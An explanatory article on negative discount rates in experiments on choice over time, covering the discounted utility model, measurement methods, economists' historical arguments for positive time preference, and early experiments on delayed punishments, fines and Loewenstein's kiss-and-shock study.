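# Negative discount rates in experiments on choice over time, and why they were long treated as anomalies

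## What a negative discount rate is and how it is measured

Many decisions are choices between outcomes at different dates, such as money now or more money later, or an operation this month or next. Economists and psychologists describe these decisions with a discount rate, the percentage by which an outcome's weight in a choice falls for each year it is delayed. A person with a positive rate wants good things early and bad things late. With a negative rate, the weight rises with delay, so both preferences reverse.

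Two ordinary choices fit a negative discount rate. Someone who has a year to pay a 100-dollar fine without any surcharge pays it the same afternoon. Someone else has two free dinners coming, one at a fancy French restaurant and one at a local Greek place, and saves the French dinner for last because they like that restaurant better. Loewenstein and Prelec (1991), in *Negative Time Preference*, asked Harvard undergraduates about these dinners, and a slight majority of those who preferred the French restaurant chose the later date for it. Loewenstein (1987), in *Anticipation and the Valuation of Delayed Consumption*, had already described people who enjoy putting off a vacation, bring forward a dental appointment or keep storing expensive champagne. The standard model of choice over time, as economists usually apply it, predicts the opposite in every case, and researchers call a regular departure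 from the model's predictions an anomaly.

### The discounted utility model

Paul Samuelson set out the standard model in a five-page article in 1937. It values a plan by taking the utility (roughly, the satisfaction) of each period, multiplying it by a weight that depends on how far off the period lies, and adding up the results:

U = Σ D(t) · u(cₜ), for t = 0, 1, 2, …, T, where D(t) = 1 / (1 + ρ)^t

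U is the value the person places on the whole plan today. Periods, usually years, are numbered by t, from today (t = 0) to the last one in the plan (T). What the person consumes in period t is cₜ, and u(cₜ) is the utility of consuming it. D(t) is the discount function, which gives the weight of an outcome at delay t relative to the same outcome now, so D(0) is 1. The rate of pure time preference, ρ (rho), measures how much less, or more if it is negative, the person cares about utility only because it comes later, apart from risk, interest or changes in wealth. Utility ten years away has a weight of 0.61 if ρ is 5 percent and 1.67 if ρ is −5 percent.

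Frederick, Loewenstein and O'Donoghue (2002) note in *Time Discounting and Time Preference*, a widely used review of the field, that the model can be applied with a zero or negative ρ, though the name "discount rate" suggests a positive number. Economists had their own reasons for adding the assumption that ρ is positive.

If F is the utility of the French dinner and G the utility of the Greek one, having the French dinner in period 1 and the Greek dinner in period 2 is worth D(1)F + D(2)G, and the reverse order is worth D(1)G + D(2)F. The advantage of having the French dinner first is therefore (F − G) × (D(1) − D(2)). Since F is larger than G, saving the French dinner for last is better only if the weights rise with delay. This inference assumes separability, meaning that the value of a series is the sum of the values of its parts, each unaffected by the others. If a plain dinner disappoints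 more after a grand one, people can have a reason to save the best for last whatever their discount function looks like.

The example of the fine does not require this assumption. Paying now costs 100 and paying in a year costs 100 × D(1), so a person who strictly prefers to pay now acts as if D(1) were above 1.

### From two dated amounts to a yearly rate

Experimenters cannot observe D(t) directly. They look for two dated amounts that a person finds equally good, or equally bad, and work out the rate that would make them equal. If 100 widgets now are as good as 120 widgets in a year, to take an example from Frederick and colleagues, the rate is 20 percent, because 120 divided by 1.2 is 100. In general:

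r = (later amount / sooner amount)^(1 / years between them) − 1

The letter r stands for the measured rate, to keep it apart from ρ.

Suppose that 100 dollars now is worth the same to someone as 95 dollars in a year. Then r = 95/100 − 1 = −5 percent, and the person would give up 5 dollars to receive the money later. Now suppose that paying 100 dollars now is as bad to someone as paying 95 dollars in a year. The rate is again −5 percent, but this person would pay 5 dollars extra to get the payment over with. In both cases, a dollar in a year counts as much as about 1.05 dollars today.

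So the same sign of discount rate implies opposite preferences about timing for gains and losses. The amounts for the positive cases in the table come from *Choice Bundling Increases Valuation of Delayed Losses More Than Gains*, a study of cigarette smokers. If a person values 900 dollars in a year at about 430 dollars today, they will choose to gain 450 dollars now rather than 900 in a year, and to lose 900 dollars in a year rather than 450 now.

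| | Positive rate (weight falls with delay) | Negative rate (weight rises with delay) |
|---|---|---|
| Gain | Takes 450 now rather than 900 in a year | Takes 95 in a year rather than 100 now |
| Loss | Pays 900 in a year rather than 450 now | Pays 100 now rather than 95 in a year |

It is easy to misread these cases. Taking a smaller gain because it comes sooner is ordinary impatience, with a positive rate. A negative rate for gains means wanting "less later than more earlier", as *When One Might Expect Negative Discount Rate?* puts it. Patience is not enough either: someone who waits for the 900 dollars instead of taking 450 has a rate below 100 percent, which may still be well above zero. The same goes for someone who pays 450 now to avoid paying 900 next year. The clear case for losses is a larger penalty sooner in place of a smaller one later, a choice that many people make to "get it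 over with", according to Tannira and Bettencourt (2026), in *Why wait?*

A yearly rate calculated with this formula cannot fall below −100 percent, because the amounts are never negative, but it has no upper limit, and short delays can make it enormous. *Twin-2K-500* (2025), a dataset of more than 2,000 people's answers to over 500 questions, applies the formula to delays of weeks and includes a choice between 7 dollars now and 6 dollars in a week. A person who found those two equally good would have a yearly rate of −99.97 percent. A person who found 6 dollars now as good as 7 in a week would have a rate of about 303,000 percent. The median rate in the dataset is 483 percent, while the mean has sixteen digits. An average of such rates is useless because a few very impatient answers outweigh all the negative ones.

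Logarithms remove this asymmetry. *Measuring Time Preferences* (Cohen, Ericson and colleagues, 2016) defines the discount rate using the natural logarithm of the ratio between weights one period apart. Under that definition, the two answers become −802 and +802 percent. The choice of definition makes little difference for small rates. For example, −5 percent becomes −5.1 percent.

### What a measured rate can contain

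A rate computed from money amounts can combine pure time preference, which is all that ρ represents, with the interest available on money and a change in how much the person expects to need the money.

Interest affects choices between earlier and later payments because people can save and borrow. Someone who can save at 4 percent can turn 100 dollars now into 104 next year, so they should refuse to give up the 100 dollars for less than 104 next year, however much they care about the future. In theory, then, these choices reveal the market interest rate and nothing about time preference.

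*Credit Constraints and the Measurement of Time Preferences* (Dean and Sautmann, 2020) gives an example in which two people with different time preferences have the same measured discount rate. Each earns 3 units in each of two periods and can save or borrow at zero interest. Utility is the logarithm of consumption, so an extra unit is worth less the more a person already consumes. One person has no pure time preference and consumes 3 and 3. The other gives the later period's utility half weight and consumes 4 and 2. When choosing between small sums at the two dates, both have a measured rate of zero, because each has already arranged spending so that an extra unit is worth the same at either date.

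Respondents' answers do not follow the theory closely. Most measured rates are far above market interest rates, and Frederick and colleagues conclude that many respondents ignore the chance to save or borrow. But the date of a payment is a poor guide to when people enjoy it. Cohen and colleagues report an experiment in which more than half of the participants who chose an immediate check over a larger one two weeks later took more than two weeks to cash their check.

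Unless interest rates are negative, acting on a negative discount rate for money costs a person money. Someone who chooses 95 dollars in a year over 100 dollars now could take the 100, keep it, and have 5 dollars more at the end of the year. Similarly, someone who chooses to pay a fine of 100 dollars now rather than 95 in a year could set the 100 aside, pay the 95 from it next year, and keep the remaining 5. People who make these choices may not have thought of keeping the money, or they may get something in return for the loss, such as not having a debt on their mind.

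They may also expect to need the money more later on. Take someone with no pure time preference at all (ρ = 0) who spends 30,000 dollars this year, expects to have only 28,500 next year, and has no means of saving or borrowing. With logarithmic utility, a small extra sum adds utility equal to the sum divided by the person's spending that year. So 100 dollars now adds 100/30,000, which is 1/300, and 95 dollars next year adds 95/28,500, which is also 1/300. The two are equally good, and the measured rate is −5 percent. Fines work the same way: losing 95 dollars in the lean year hurts as much as losing 100 today. The general rule for this case is

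1 + r = (1 + ρ) × (next year's spending / this year's spending)

which means that even a person with a positive ρ of 2 percent has a measured rate of about −8 percent if spending is about to fall by a tenth.

The example depends on the person having no drawer to keep cash in. If they could keep cash, they would save some for the lean year until an extra dollar was worth the same in both years, and the measured rate would rise to zero. Few people are completely unable to save, but partial limits seem to matter. In data from 1,013 households in Mali, Dean and Sautmann found that measured rates fell when income rose unexpectedly and were lower in households with more savings. In an older American panel of 1,194 people, discussed by Cohen and colleagues, measured rates also fell when a household's finances improved. Most people in experiments probably expect to grow richer, which raises their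 measured rates, and Frederick and colleagues accordingly list changing need as an upward bias.

They also list inflation and doubt about whether a later payment will arrive, which both raise the measured rate for gains. Anticipation can lower the measured rate, through savouring (pleasure felt while waiting for something good) or dread (displeasure felt while waiting for something bad). Tannira and Bettencourt model dread by discounting a loss of fixed size at 5 percent per unit of time and adding displeasure equal to 7.5 percent of the loss for each unit of time spent waiting. At short delays the effective rate is the difference, −2.5 percent, so the person does best to take the loss at once, even though the underlying discount rate is positive. Frederick and colleagues would not count dread as time preference, because it changes how much utility an outcome brings, not how much weight each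 moment's utility gets.

A second hundred dollars is worth less than the first. This pushes a measured discount rate further from zero than the pure rate, but in the simplest model it cannot change the sign. Cohen and colleagues show that if people spend money when they receive it, ignore their other spending, and have utility proportional to the amount raised to the power 1 − γ (with γ between 0 and 1), the pure rate is (1 − γ) times the measured logarithmic rate. If γ is one half, a measured rate of −5.1 percent corresponds to a pure rate of −2.6 percent.

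Negative discounting here means choices that imply a negative discount rate, whatever their cause. Negative pure time preference is one possible cause, but a negative measured rate is not enough to establish it.

### Choice tasks, price lists and matching tasks

In a choice task, people pick one of two dated outcomes. A single choice only bounds the discount rate. For example, a person who prefers 100 dollars today to 120 in a year has a rate of at least 20 percent. To detect a negative rate for gains, the experimenter has to include a pair in which the sooner sum is at least as large as the later one, and see whether anyone still waits. For losses, the sooner loss has to be at least as large as the later one, and choosing the sooner loss indicates a negative rate. Earlier questions also influence later answers. Frederick and colleagues warn that a series offering only an immediate reward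 against a larger future one suggests to people that they should discount.

A price list is a series of choices between a sooner and a later sum, with one sum fixed and the other changing in steps. The point where a person switches from one date to the other gives a range for their discount rate. In Mali, Dean and Sautmann fixed the later sum at 300 CFA francs in a week, worth about 60 US cents, and raised the sum available today from 50 to 400 francs in steps of 50. The last two rows offered 350 and 400 francs today against 300 in a week, so a respondent who still chose to wait when offered 350 has a negative rate. Cheung (2024), in *Time Preference*, describes the usual list, which starts with two equal sums, where researchers expect essentially everyone to choose the sooner one, and then raises the later sum. That list cannot measure how negative a person's rate is. Some experimenters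 shorten the procedure with a staircase, in which each answer determines the next pair of sums.

In a matching task, people state how many dollars in a year would be as good to them as 100 dollars now. A single answer gives an exact discount rate, and the rate can be negative, because people can write a number below 100, such as 95, unless the instructions rule it out. But the answers can be crude. Many people asked what sum in n years would equal 100 dollars today just multiply 100 by n. The answers also depend heavily on which amount is left blank. In one experiment that Frederick and colleagues describe, the median respondent wanted 10,000 dollars in thirty years to match 100 today, a rate of 16.6 percent a year. When people were asked what sum today would match 100 dollars in thirty years, the median answer was 50, a rate of 2.3 percent. Matching is also hard to run with real money, because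 the payment rule that gives people a reason to answer honestly is complicated to explain. Cheung concludes that the field still has no gold standard for measuring time preference.

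## Why economists expected positive rates, 1834 to 1981

Frederick and colleagues point out that nearly everyone who uses the discounted utility model assumes the discount rate ρ is positive, although the formula does not require it. The assumption predates the model, beginning with nineteenth-century writers who wanted to know what keeps people from saving. Twentieth-century economists then added logical arguments that a rate of zero or below could not be right.

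### From Rae to Fisher

The Scottish economist John Rae began the economic study of choice over time in 1834. Adam Smith had explained national wealth by the amount of labour that goes into producing capital, and Rae asked why some nations devote more labour to this than others. He attributed the difference to a psychological trait, "the effective desire of accumulation". In his account, people save more if they care about their heirs and have habits of self-restraint. They save less if a pleasure within reach excites them or if their lives are uncertain, which is why Rae thought sailors and soldiers were spendthrift. Rae did not think that reason itself favours the present. The American economist Irving Fisher, in *The Theory of Interest* (1930), quotes Rae's view that people who lived for ever and followed reason alone would give a pleasure or pain fifty years off the same attention as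 one fifty minutes off.

Nassau Senior, writing in 1836, also took equal treatment of present and future as the starting point, and attributed impatience to the pain of self-denial. William Stanley Jevons and his son Herbert assumed instead that people care only about what they feel now, and provide for the future because looking forward to it is pleasant now. On this view, people will put off a pleasure, even one that does not grow with waiting, if the extra anticipation outweighs the enjoyment they forgo today. This is savouring under another name. Alfred Marshall likewise advised anyone calculating a discount rate to "make allowance for the pleasures of expectation", a line that *Anticipation and the Valuation of Delayed Consumption* uses as its epigraph. One of the main explanations for negative rates was therefore in print long before anyone measured such a rate.

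Later writers gave more attention to a mistake that only makes people undervalue the future. The Austrian economist Eugen von Böhm-Bawerk argued in 1889 that people underestimate their future wants because they imagine them incompletely or not at all. In *The Positive Theory of Capital*, he built a theory of interest around the higher value of present goods, although he introduced the idea by claiming only that they are worth more "as a rule". Arthur Pigou wrote in 1920 that "our telescopic faculty is defective", so that future pleasures look smaller than they are.

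Böhm-Bawerk also began to treat choice over time as dividing resources between dates, much as a household divides its budget between housing and food. Frederick and colleagues credit Fisher with putting this into a diagram that shows this year's consumption on one axis and next year's on the other. The rate at which a person would swap one for the other depends on how they feel about time and on how much they have in each year. Isolating pure time preference therefore requires looking at the rate where consumption is the same in both years, because unequal consumption can easily make it negative.

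### Fisher's biscuits, figs and sheep

Fisher used "impatience" and "time preference" for the overall rate, the percentage by which a person wants one more unit now more than one more unit later. This corresponds to the measured rate r, not to ρ. Fisher wrote that "Impatience may be and sometimes is negative!" and gave the example of someone who owns a strawberry patch. In winter, the owner might promise two boxes from the next crop, six months away, for one box today. In summer, the same person might give up two boxes for one box in winter. If two boxes is the most they would give each time, then without any change in their character, their yearly rate is 300 percent in winter and −75 percent in summer.

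Fisher also thought it "too narrow" to call the preference for a dinner or a dollar this year a fundamental attribute of human nature. His example was someone like Robinson Crusoe on a barren island, with plenty of food that will not last beyond this year. Such a person would gladly accept less back than they lent. But this is again because they have plenty now and will have little later, so it does not require a negative ρ.

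Three imaginary stores of food help distinguish interest from time preference. In the first, shipwrecked sailors each have a stock of hard-tack, a biscuit that keeps indefinitely, and no hope of getting other food. Nobody would borrow 100 pounds and repay 105, because they could eat 100 pounds of their own and be only 100 short next year. Nobody would lend 100 pounds for 95 next year either, because they could store the 100. The interest rate must therefore be zero. Each sailor's measured rate of time preference is also zero, because they can all shift biscuits between years until they value a pound equally in both. Fisher observed that the spendthrift and the miser still differ, but only in how they spread their biscuits over time.

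In the second case, the sailors have figs, half of which spoil each year, so the interest rate is −50 percent. In the third, they have a flock of sheep that gives 100 units of mutton and wool today or 110 next year, so the rate is 10 percent.

The table adds two sailors to each case, one with a ρ of 2 percent and one with a ρ of −2 percent, both with logarithmic utility. The last two columns show how much each sailor would plan to consume next year for every 100 units consumed this year.

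| Store | 100 units kept for a year become | Interest rate, and measured rate of both sailors | Next year's consumption if ρ = 2% | Next year's consumption if ρ = −2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard-tack | 100 | 0% | 98 | 102 |
| Figs | 50 | −50% | 49 | 51 |
| Sheep | 110 | 10% | 108 | 112 |

The sailor who prefers utility sooner has a measured rate of −50 percent with figs, while the sailor who prefers utility later has a measured rate of 10 percent with sheep. A negative interest rate is therefore not evidence of negative pure time preference, and the positive rates seen in ordinary life do not rule it out.

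Fisher found no necessary reason, in human nature or the physical world, why interest should be positive. It is usually positive because crops and animals grow, and because people who want figs next year can plant fig trees or preserve the figs they have. Even so, Fisher thought that something like a negative rate does occasionally occur with strawberries, because they spoil.

### Samuelson and Koopmans

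Seven years later, Samuelson combined all these motives into a single number in an article whose main purpose was to find a way to measure utility, as Fievet (2021) shows in *Decision over Time as a By-Product of a Measure of Utility*. What people buy at given prices reveals which of two baskets they prefer, but not by how much. Samuelson therefore imagined a person who receives a sum of money, spends it over a period and earns interest on whatever is unspent. The way spending rises or falls over the period would reveal how quickly the value of extra income falls as income rises. This calculation depends on how the person compares utility at different dates, and Samuelson assumed a constant discount rate "for simplicity".

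Samuelson also suggested finding the discount rate by looking for the interest rate at which a person spends the same amount at every date. The two rates would then be equal. Someone with a ρ of −2 percent would spend evenly only if their savings shrank by 2 percent a year. An experiment with shrinking savings would be odd, but the mathematics allows a negative rate.

Samuelson called the assumption that people maximise a discounted sum "completely arbitrary" and denied that it had any connection with welfare. In 1952 he also questioned separability, remarking that the wine he drank yesterday could affect his choice between wine and milk today. Economists still adopted the model quickly. Frederick and colleagues attribute this to its simplicity and its resemblance to the compound interest formula, since no empirical research supported it.

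The first formal argument for a positive rate came from the economist Tjalling Koopmans, in *Stationary Ordinal Utility and Impatience* (1960). Koopmans considered how a person ranks consumption programmes that go on for ever. He assumed that small changes in a programme make only small differences to its utility, that what happens in the first period matters, and that there is a best programme and a worst one. He also assumed that delaying two programmes by the same amount of time does not change which is better, and that consumption in one period does not affect the value of consumption in another. He proved that anyone who ranks programmes in this way must be impatient, at least for broad classes of programmes.

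It is easiest to see why if utilities simply add up. Each period's weight is then a fixed multiple of the weight before it, and the difference in utility between the best and worst programmes is the difference for one period times

1 + m + m² + m³ + …

where m is the multiple. If m is 0.98, the series adds up to 50. If m is 1 or more, it has no finite sum, so the formula cannot assign utilities to all the programmes. But this difficulty comes from the endless future. Over 60 periods the sum is finite whatever m is: 60 if m is 1, and about 116 if ρ is −2 percent.

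Like Samuelson, Koopmans was modest about his work, and admitted that the assumption of no links between periods was not very realistic. According to Frederick and colleagues, he aimed only to show that people must have positive time preference under certain well-specified conditions. Other economists mostly overlooked these caveats and took the result as further support for the discounted utility model.

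### Postponing consumption for ever

Koopmans returned to the problem in a study of economic growth in *Study week on the econometric approach to development planning*. He tried positive, zero and negative discount rates for the utility of future generations in a model economy that divides its output between consumption and investment. Zero was the lowest rate at which a best path existed. With a negative rate, it is always better for people to wait longer before enjoying what they have saved, so they never enjoy it. Koopmans later named this the paradox of the indefinitely postponed splurge.

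This troubled Koopmans, because there are ethical reasons for not discounting. The philosopher and mathematician Frank Ramsey had rejected discounting future utility on such grounds in 1928. In Koopmans's model a planner can give every generation equal weight, but only by counting utility per head. If the population grows for ever and larger generations count for more, the planner has to discount. Koopmans concluded that an open-ended future puts mathematical limits on "the autonomy of ethical thought". A discussant in the *Study week* volume objected that the difficulty disappears if the horizon is finite, and that if time has no beginning either, positive rates also become impossible and only zero is left. The discussant thought it a fallacy to conclude from such results that people have no choice about how to weigh the future. In his Nobel lecture, *Concepts of Optimality and Their Uses*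 (1975), Koopmans held that the question of discounting should not be settled "entirely on a priori grounds", since most decision makers will first want to know what they would have to do at a given rate.

Economists have made a similar argument about individuals. Its best-known advocates, Olson and Bailey (1981), called the case for positive time preference "absolutely compelling" in *Positive Time Preference*. As Frederick and colleagues summarise it, a person with a zero or negative ρ who can earn a positive return on savings should put off all consumption for ever.

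Suppose that utility is linear, so that an extra dollar of consumption is always worth the same, however much the person already consumes. A dollar consumed today is worth 1. If the person saves it for t years at an interest rate i, it grows to (1 + i)^t dollars, each with a weight of 1/(1 + ρ)^t, and its value today is

((1 + i) / (1 + ρ))^t

With a return of 3 percent and a ρ of −2 percent, this comes to 1.05 after one year, 1.64 after ten years and 145 after a hundred. Waiting another year is always better. A person who lives forever and keeps following this reasoning never consumes anything, which is the worst possible plan.

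The argument holds under these assumptions, but it also rules out positive rates below the interest rate. The expression grows whenever ρ is lower than i, so someone with a ρ of 1 percent and a return of 3 percent would also postpone everything. If utility were linear and life endless, the argument would show that every saver's ρ is at least as high as the interest rate, which nobody wants to claim.

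A finite life changes the result only a little as long as utility is linear. Someone who expects to live for 60 years would then starve for 59 and consume everything in the last. A sensible plan also requires diminishing marginal utility. The Austrian economist Ludwig von Mises had argued that a person without a preference for earlier satisfaction would never consume at all. An essay on the economics site Econlib (2005) gives a counterexample in which someone on an island has two bananas and two days. If the utility of bananas is, say, the square root of the number eaten in a day, eating one each day gives 1 + 1 = 2, while saving both for the second day gives about 1.41, so even a perfectly patient person eats one on the first day.

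The same holds when savings earn interest and ρ is negative. Take a person with 100 dollars, three periods to live, logarithmic utility, a return of 3 percent and a ρ of −2 percent. Giving up a dollar in the first period costs 1/c₀ in utility, where c₀ is what the person consumes in that period. It provides 1.03 dollars in the next period, each worth 1/c₁, with a weight of 1/0.98. In the best plan the cost and the benefit are equal:

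1/c₀ = (1.03 / 0.98) × 1/c₁, so c₁/c₀ = 1.03/0.98 ≈ 1.051

Consumption therefore grows by about 5.1 percent a period. The first period's share of wealth is 1 divided by the sum of the three weights, 1/(1 + 1.020 + 1.041), or about 32.7 percent. The person spends $32.66 in the first period, $34.33 in the second and $36.08 in the third. If ρ were +2 percent, the first period's share would be 34.0 percent. Changing the sign of the rate changes that share by just over one percentage point, and the person doesn't put off all consumption at either rate.

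Both conditions matter. If the same person lived for ever, logarithmic utility would not be enough, because each added period would shrink the first period's share towards zero. A zero or negative rate is therefore a problem for a planner considering endless generations, but not for a person deciding about their own life.

An example with only three periods understates how much a negative rate would shift consumption, though. Over 60 years with the same return, a person with a ρ of −2 percent would spend only 0.9 percent of their wealth in the first year, compared with 2.8 percent at a ρ of +2 percent, and would consume about 19 times as much in the last year as in the first. Loewenstein and Prelec restate the case for positive time preference in roughly these terms, arguing that a negative rate for all choices would require harsh cuts in present consumption that people are not observed to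 make. This argument is stronger than the one based on a paradox about infinity because it relies on what people do. Its strength depends on how fast marginal utility falls. If utility is −1/c instead of the logarithm of c, consumption in the last year is only about 4.3 times that in the first. The evidence also concerns a single rate for everything a person consumes over a lifetime, so people could still have negative rates for particular kinds of events.

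Frederick and colleagues find an argument by the philosopher Derek Parfit more compelling. Parfit held that a person's hopes, plans and loves change over the years, so their distant future self is to some degree another person, and that it cannot be irrational to care less about that self. This argument would justify a positive discount rate, but it does not imply that people have one. Frederick later tested whether people who see their own identity as less stable discount money more, and found no relation.

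By 1981, data had also given economists little reason to expect negative rates. *Anticipation and the Valuation of Delayed Consumption* notes that earlier attempts to estimate individual discount rates had given no reason to doubt that they were positive. In some statistical work on saving, economists treat a negative estimate as a sign that the model is wrong.

### Money that a person can keep

A simpler argument applies to sums of money, and it does not depend on an endless life or on the shape of the utility function. Someone offered 100 dollars now or 95 in a year can take the 100, keep it in a drawer, and spend some of it sooner if they need to. The 95 is therefore a dominated option, meaning that another option is at least as good in every respect and better in some. This is why Fisher's sailors would not lend 100 pounds of hard-tack for 95.

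The argument applies to anyone who prefers more money to less, whatever their ρ. A person with a ρ of −5 percent, who would rather enjoy things next year, should also take the 100 dollars now and spend it next year. Turning down the 95 dollars is therefore not evidence of positive pure time preference. If people realize they can keep the money in a drawer, a choice between sums of money cannot reveal a negative ρ even in those who have one.

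Keeping money in a drawer guarantees a return of zero only if the drawer is safe. Fisher pointed out that interest can fall below zero by as much as it costs to store a commodity, and that even interest on money may be negative when there is enough danger of loss or theft, as in a riot or an invasion. If there is a 10 percent chance that a thief will take 100 dollars from the drawer, keeping the money there is worth 90 dollars on average, so a safe promise of 95 dollars is better.

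The person also has to be able to leave the money alone. Suppose someone wants the money for next year's holiday but knows that if they took 100 dollars now, they would fritter away 10 before then. They would have 90 left for the holiday, so it is reasonable to wait for 95 instead, and doing so doesn't show that they give next year's utility more weight. People may also not find the argument persuasive. Loewenstein and Prelec report that when experimenters explained a version of it to museum visitors choosing between rising and falling wages, it had little effect.

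People can store money, but not pains, dinners or visits. Someone who pays a larger fine early loses money they could have kept, but someone who takes a slightly stronger electric shock now instead of a weaker one later gives up no such saving. Similarly, someone who receives a dinner tonight cannot save it for next month, unless it comes as a voucher they can use at any time.

The postponement argument would apply to that voucher if it never expired. A person with a constant negative rate would then never use it, like the people who keep storing their champagne. But if the choice is between dinner in one month and dinner in two, a person with a negative rate picks the second month, the last date available. For pains, the paradox arises with a positive rate instead. Someone with a positive rate and no deadline would put off the dentist for ever, while someone with a negative rate would get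 the pain over with.

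## Early experiments on single gains and losses, 1969 to 2000

By the early 1960s, psychologists were offering people a choice between a real shock now and the same shock later, and people tended to choose the immediate one. Storage cannot explain this choice, because pain cannot be stored. Rats did much the same when Knapp, Kause and Perkins (1959) let them choose between an immediate shock and a moderately delayed one. Loewenstein, who cites these experiments in *Anticipation and the Valuation of Delayed Consumption*, adds that rats waiting for a shock have a faster heartbeat and higher blood pressure. Fear during the wait may therefore explain the choice.

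### Punishments now or later

Mischel, Grusec and Masters (1969) compared punishments with rewards and used longer waits. *Gains and losses in intertemporal preferences* (Faralla, Benuzzi and colleagues, 2013) describes the four 1969 experiments. In the first, children stated their preferences among outcomes that would come immediately or after a day, a week or three weeks. The rewards were 50 cents, 80 cents, a notepad and six packs of chewing gum. The punishments were eating a can of bad-tasting food, listening to a noise for 15 minutes, spending half an hour with an unpleasant teacher, and doing four difficult tasks in front of the class.

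The children wanted the rewards at once and valued them less the longer the wait. As a group, they showed no preference about when the punishments came. A second experiment, with both dates in the future, gave the same results.

Adults also wanted rewards early, but they preferred early punishments too. *Pain Now or Later* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2015) lists bad-tasting food, a very bitter drink, an electric shock and a test with painful cold among the punishments. The preference for early punishments was weak, so Mischel and colleagues ran a fourth experiment with only shocks, which were stronger and longer for one group than for the other. People tended to choose the earlier shock whatever its strength.

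These choices imply a negative discount rate but do not show how negative it was, since nobody had to accept a worse punishment to have it early. The children's result is also ambiguous, because a group without an overall preference may consist of children who don't care about the date, or of equal numbers who strongly prefer an earlier or a later date.

Mischel and colleagues tested whether anxious people were more likely to choose early shocks and found no correlation. This is evidence against general anxiety as the explanation, but someone who is calm in most situations can still dislike waiting for a shock.

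### Small debts and traffic fines

Yates and Watts (1975) tested whether people would also choose to lose money sooner. Their participants chose between payments of 1 or 2 dollars due in 15, 35 or 75 days. Some payments were certain, and others had a 60 percent chance of falling due. Yates and Watts classed participants as "advancers", who generally chose the earlier date, or "deferrers", who generally chose the later one. Among those facing losses, there were 8 of each. In a comparison group choosing between gains, 18 of 19 were advancers.

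Half of the 16 people facing losses behaved as if they had a negative discount rate, but with so few people the true share could be anywhere from about a quarter to three quarters. The stakes were also tiny. Two dollars kept for 75 days at 5 percent interest earns about two cents, so paying early cost almost nothing.

Yates and Watts did not think that people generally want to bring losses forward. They suspected that participants in the earlier experiments had not separated the punishment from their compensation for taking part, and so had not seen it as a real loss. This explanation could apply to a can of bad food, which a participant may regard as part of the job and want to finish. It is less convincing for electric shocks, which hurt whatever the participant earns. Perhaps the more important difference between the experiments is that few people worry about a debt of two dollars.

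The economist Richard Thaler (1981) moved from small debts to sums of up to 3,000 dollars, and from waits of days to waits of up to ten years. He used matching tasks. Frederick and colleagues report median answers of 60 dollars in a year to match 15 now, and 4,000 in a year to match 3,000 now. By the formula for r, those are rates of 300 and 33 percent. This change in the measured rate with the size of the amounts is called the magnitude effect.

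On another form, people said how much they would pay for a traffic fine of 15, 100 or 250 dollars if they could delay payment by three months, a year or three years. According to *Are Impulsive Decisions Always Irrational?*, the discount rates for gains were three to ten times as high as those for losses. Researchers call this difference the sign effect. The discounted utility model, as economists usually apply it, does not predict this effect because it uses the same discount rate for good and bad outcomes.

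The sign effect is not evidence of negative discounting, because it can occur when both rates are positive. Someone with a rate of 30 percent for gains and 5 percent for fines still prefers to pay a fine later if the amount is the same. Thaler's method was also poorly suited to finding negative rates. Someone who wanted to get a 100-dollar ticket over with would have to write that they would pay less than 100 dollars in a year, which is an odd answer to a question that presents the delay as a favour. Thaler also reported medians, and a median rate of 5 percent is compatible with two fifths of respondents having negative rates.

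### Who moves the date

Ben-Zion, Rapoport and Yagil (1989) varied whether people started from the earlier or the later date. They gave 204 economics and finance students four kinds of problem: postponing a receipt, postponing a payment, bringing a receipt forward and bringing a payment forward. They combined these with four delays (six months, one year, two years and four years) and four sums (40, 200, 1,000 and 5,000 dollars), making 64 combinations.

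They worked out individual discount rates from the answers and used them to test four explanations. The classical hypothesis, that the rate is the same whatever the problem, delay or sum, failed, and an explanation based on segmented financial markets also did poorly. The results supported two psychological explanations. One is that people attach some risk to anything delayed, even when nobody mentions risk. The other is that people want compensation for any change in their financial position.

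The compensation hypothesis can explain negative rates without assuming dread. A person might regard 200 dollars now and 206 in a year as equal, a rate of 3 percent, but want an extra 10 dollars for agreeing to any change of plan. The table shows how this person would answer.

| What the experimenter proposes | The person's answer | Measured rate |
|---|---|---|
| Postpone a receipt of 200 by a year | Wants 216 | 8.0% |
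| Postpone a payment of 200 by a year | Will pay 196 | −2.0% |
| Bring forward a receipt of 206 due in a year | Wants 210 now | −1.9% |
| Bring forward a payment of 206 due in a year | Will pay 190 now | 8.4% |

The person has the same attitude to time in every row, but two of the four rates are negative, one of them for a gain, because the person dislikes rearrangements. Frederick and colleagues report that both this experiment and a later one by Shelley (1993) found the corresponding pattern in real answers about losses, with people demanding more to bring a payment forward than they would pay to put it off. People also wanted more to wait for a gain than they would give up to have it sooner.

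Framing of this kind could produce part of Thaler's sign effect. Thaler compared a postponed receipt with a postponed payment, the first two rows of the table, where the rates differ most in the expected direction. Comparing the last two rows would reverse the effect. But framing does not seem to explain the whole sign effect, because Faralla and colleagues report that rates were also lower for losses than for gains in the four-problem experiment.

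Loewenstein (1988) also found lower rates for losses and suggested that waiting for a loss is unpleasant in itself. Waiting for a gain can be pleasant, but also frustrating, especially when the delay is unexpected. Prelec and Loewenstein (1998) showed how an unpaid bill could trouble people. They asked participants to rate ways of paying for a holiday in a luxury apartment that cost 3,000 dollars for three weeks. Most preferred to pay beforehand, or at least to spread the payments through the holiday, and mainly avoided plans that left all the paying until afterwards.

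Choosing to pay the same sum earlier implies a negative discount rate for the payment. In this case, though, the order of payment and holiday matters as well as the date. A holiday may be more enjoyable if it is already paid for, and someone who thinks so would pay early even if they didn't mind debts at other times.

### A kiss, a shock and four dollars

Loewenstein had tested the effect of waiting more directly in his 1987 paper, using outcomes that were easy to imagine. Thirty undergraduates stated the most they would pay now to obtain or avoid each of five outcomes: gaining $4, getting a kiss from the film star of their choice, losing $4, losing $1,000, and receiving a non-lethal 110-volt electric shock. Each outcome would occur immediately or after three hours, one day, three days, one year or ten years, and Loewenstein told the students to assume that it was certain.

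The table shows the average price for three of the delays, as a multiple of what the same students would pay for an immediate outcome. These multiples are the discount function D(t) from the opening section, measured in money.

| Outcome | In three days | In one year | In ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kiss from a film star | 1.78 | 1.31 | 0.64 |
| Avoiding an electric shock | 1.01 | 1.23 | 1.84 |
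| Avoiding a loss of 1,000 dollars | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.68 |
| Avoiding a loss of 4 dollars | 0.75 | 0.54 | 0.32 |
| Gaining 4 dollars | 0.74 | 0.46 | 0.21 |

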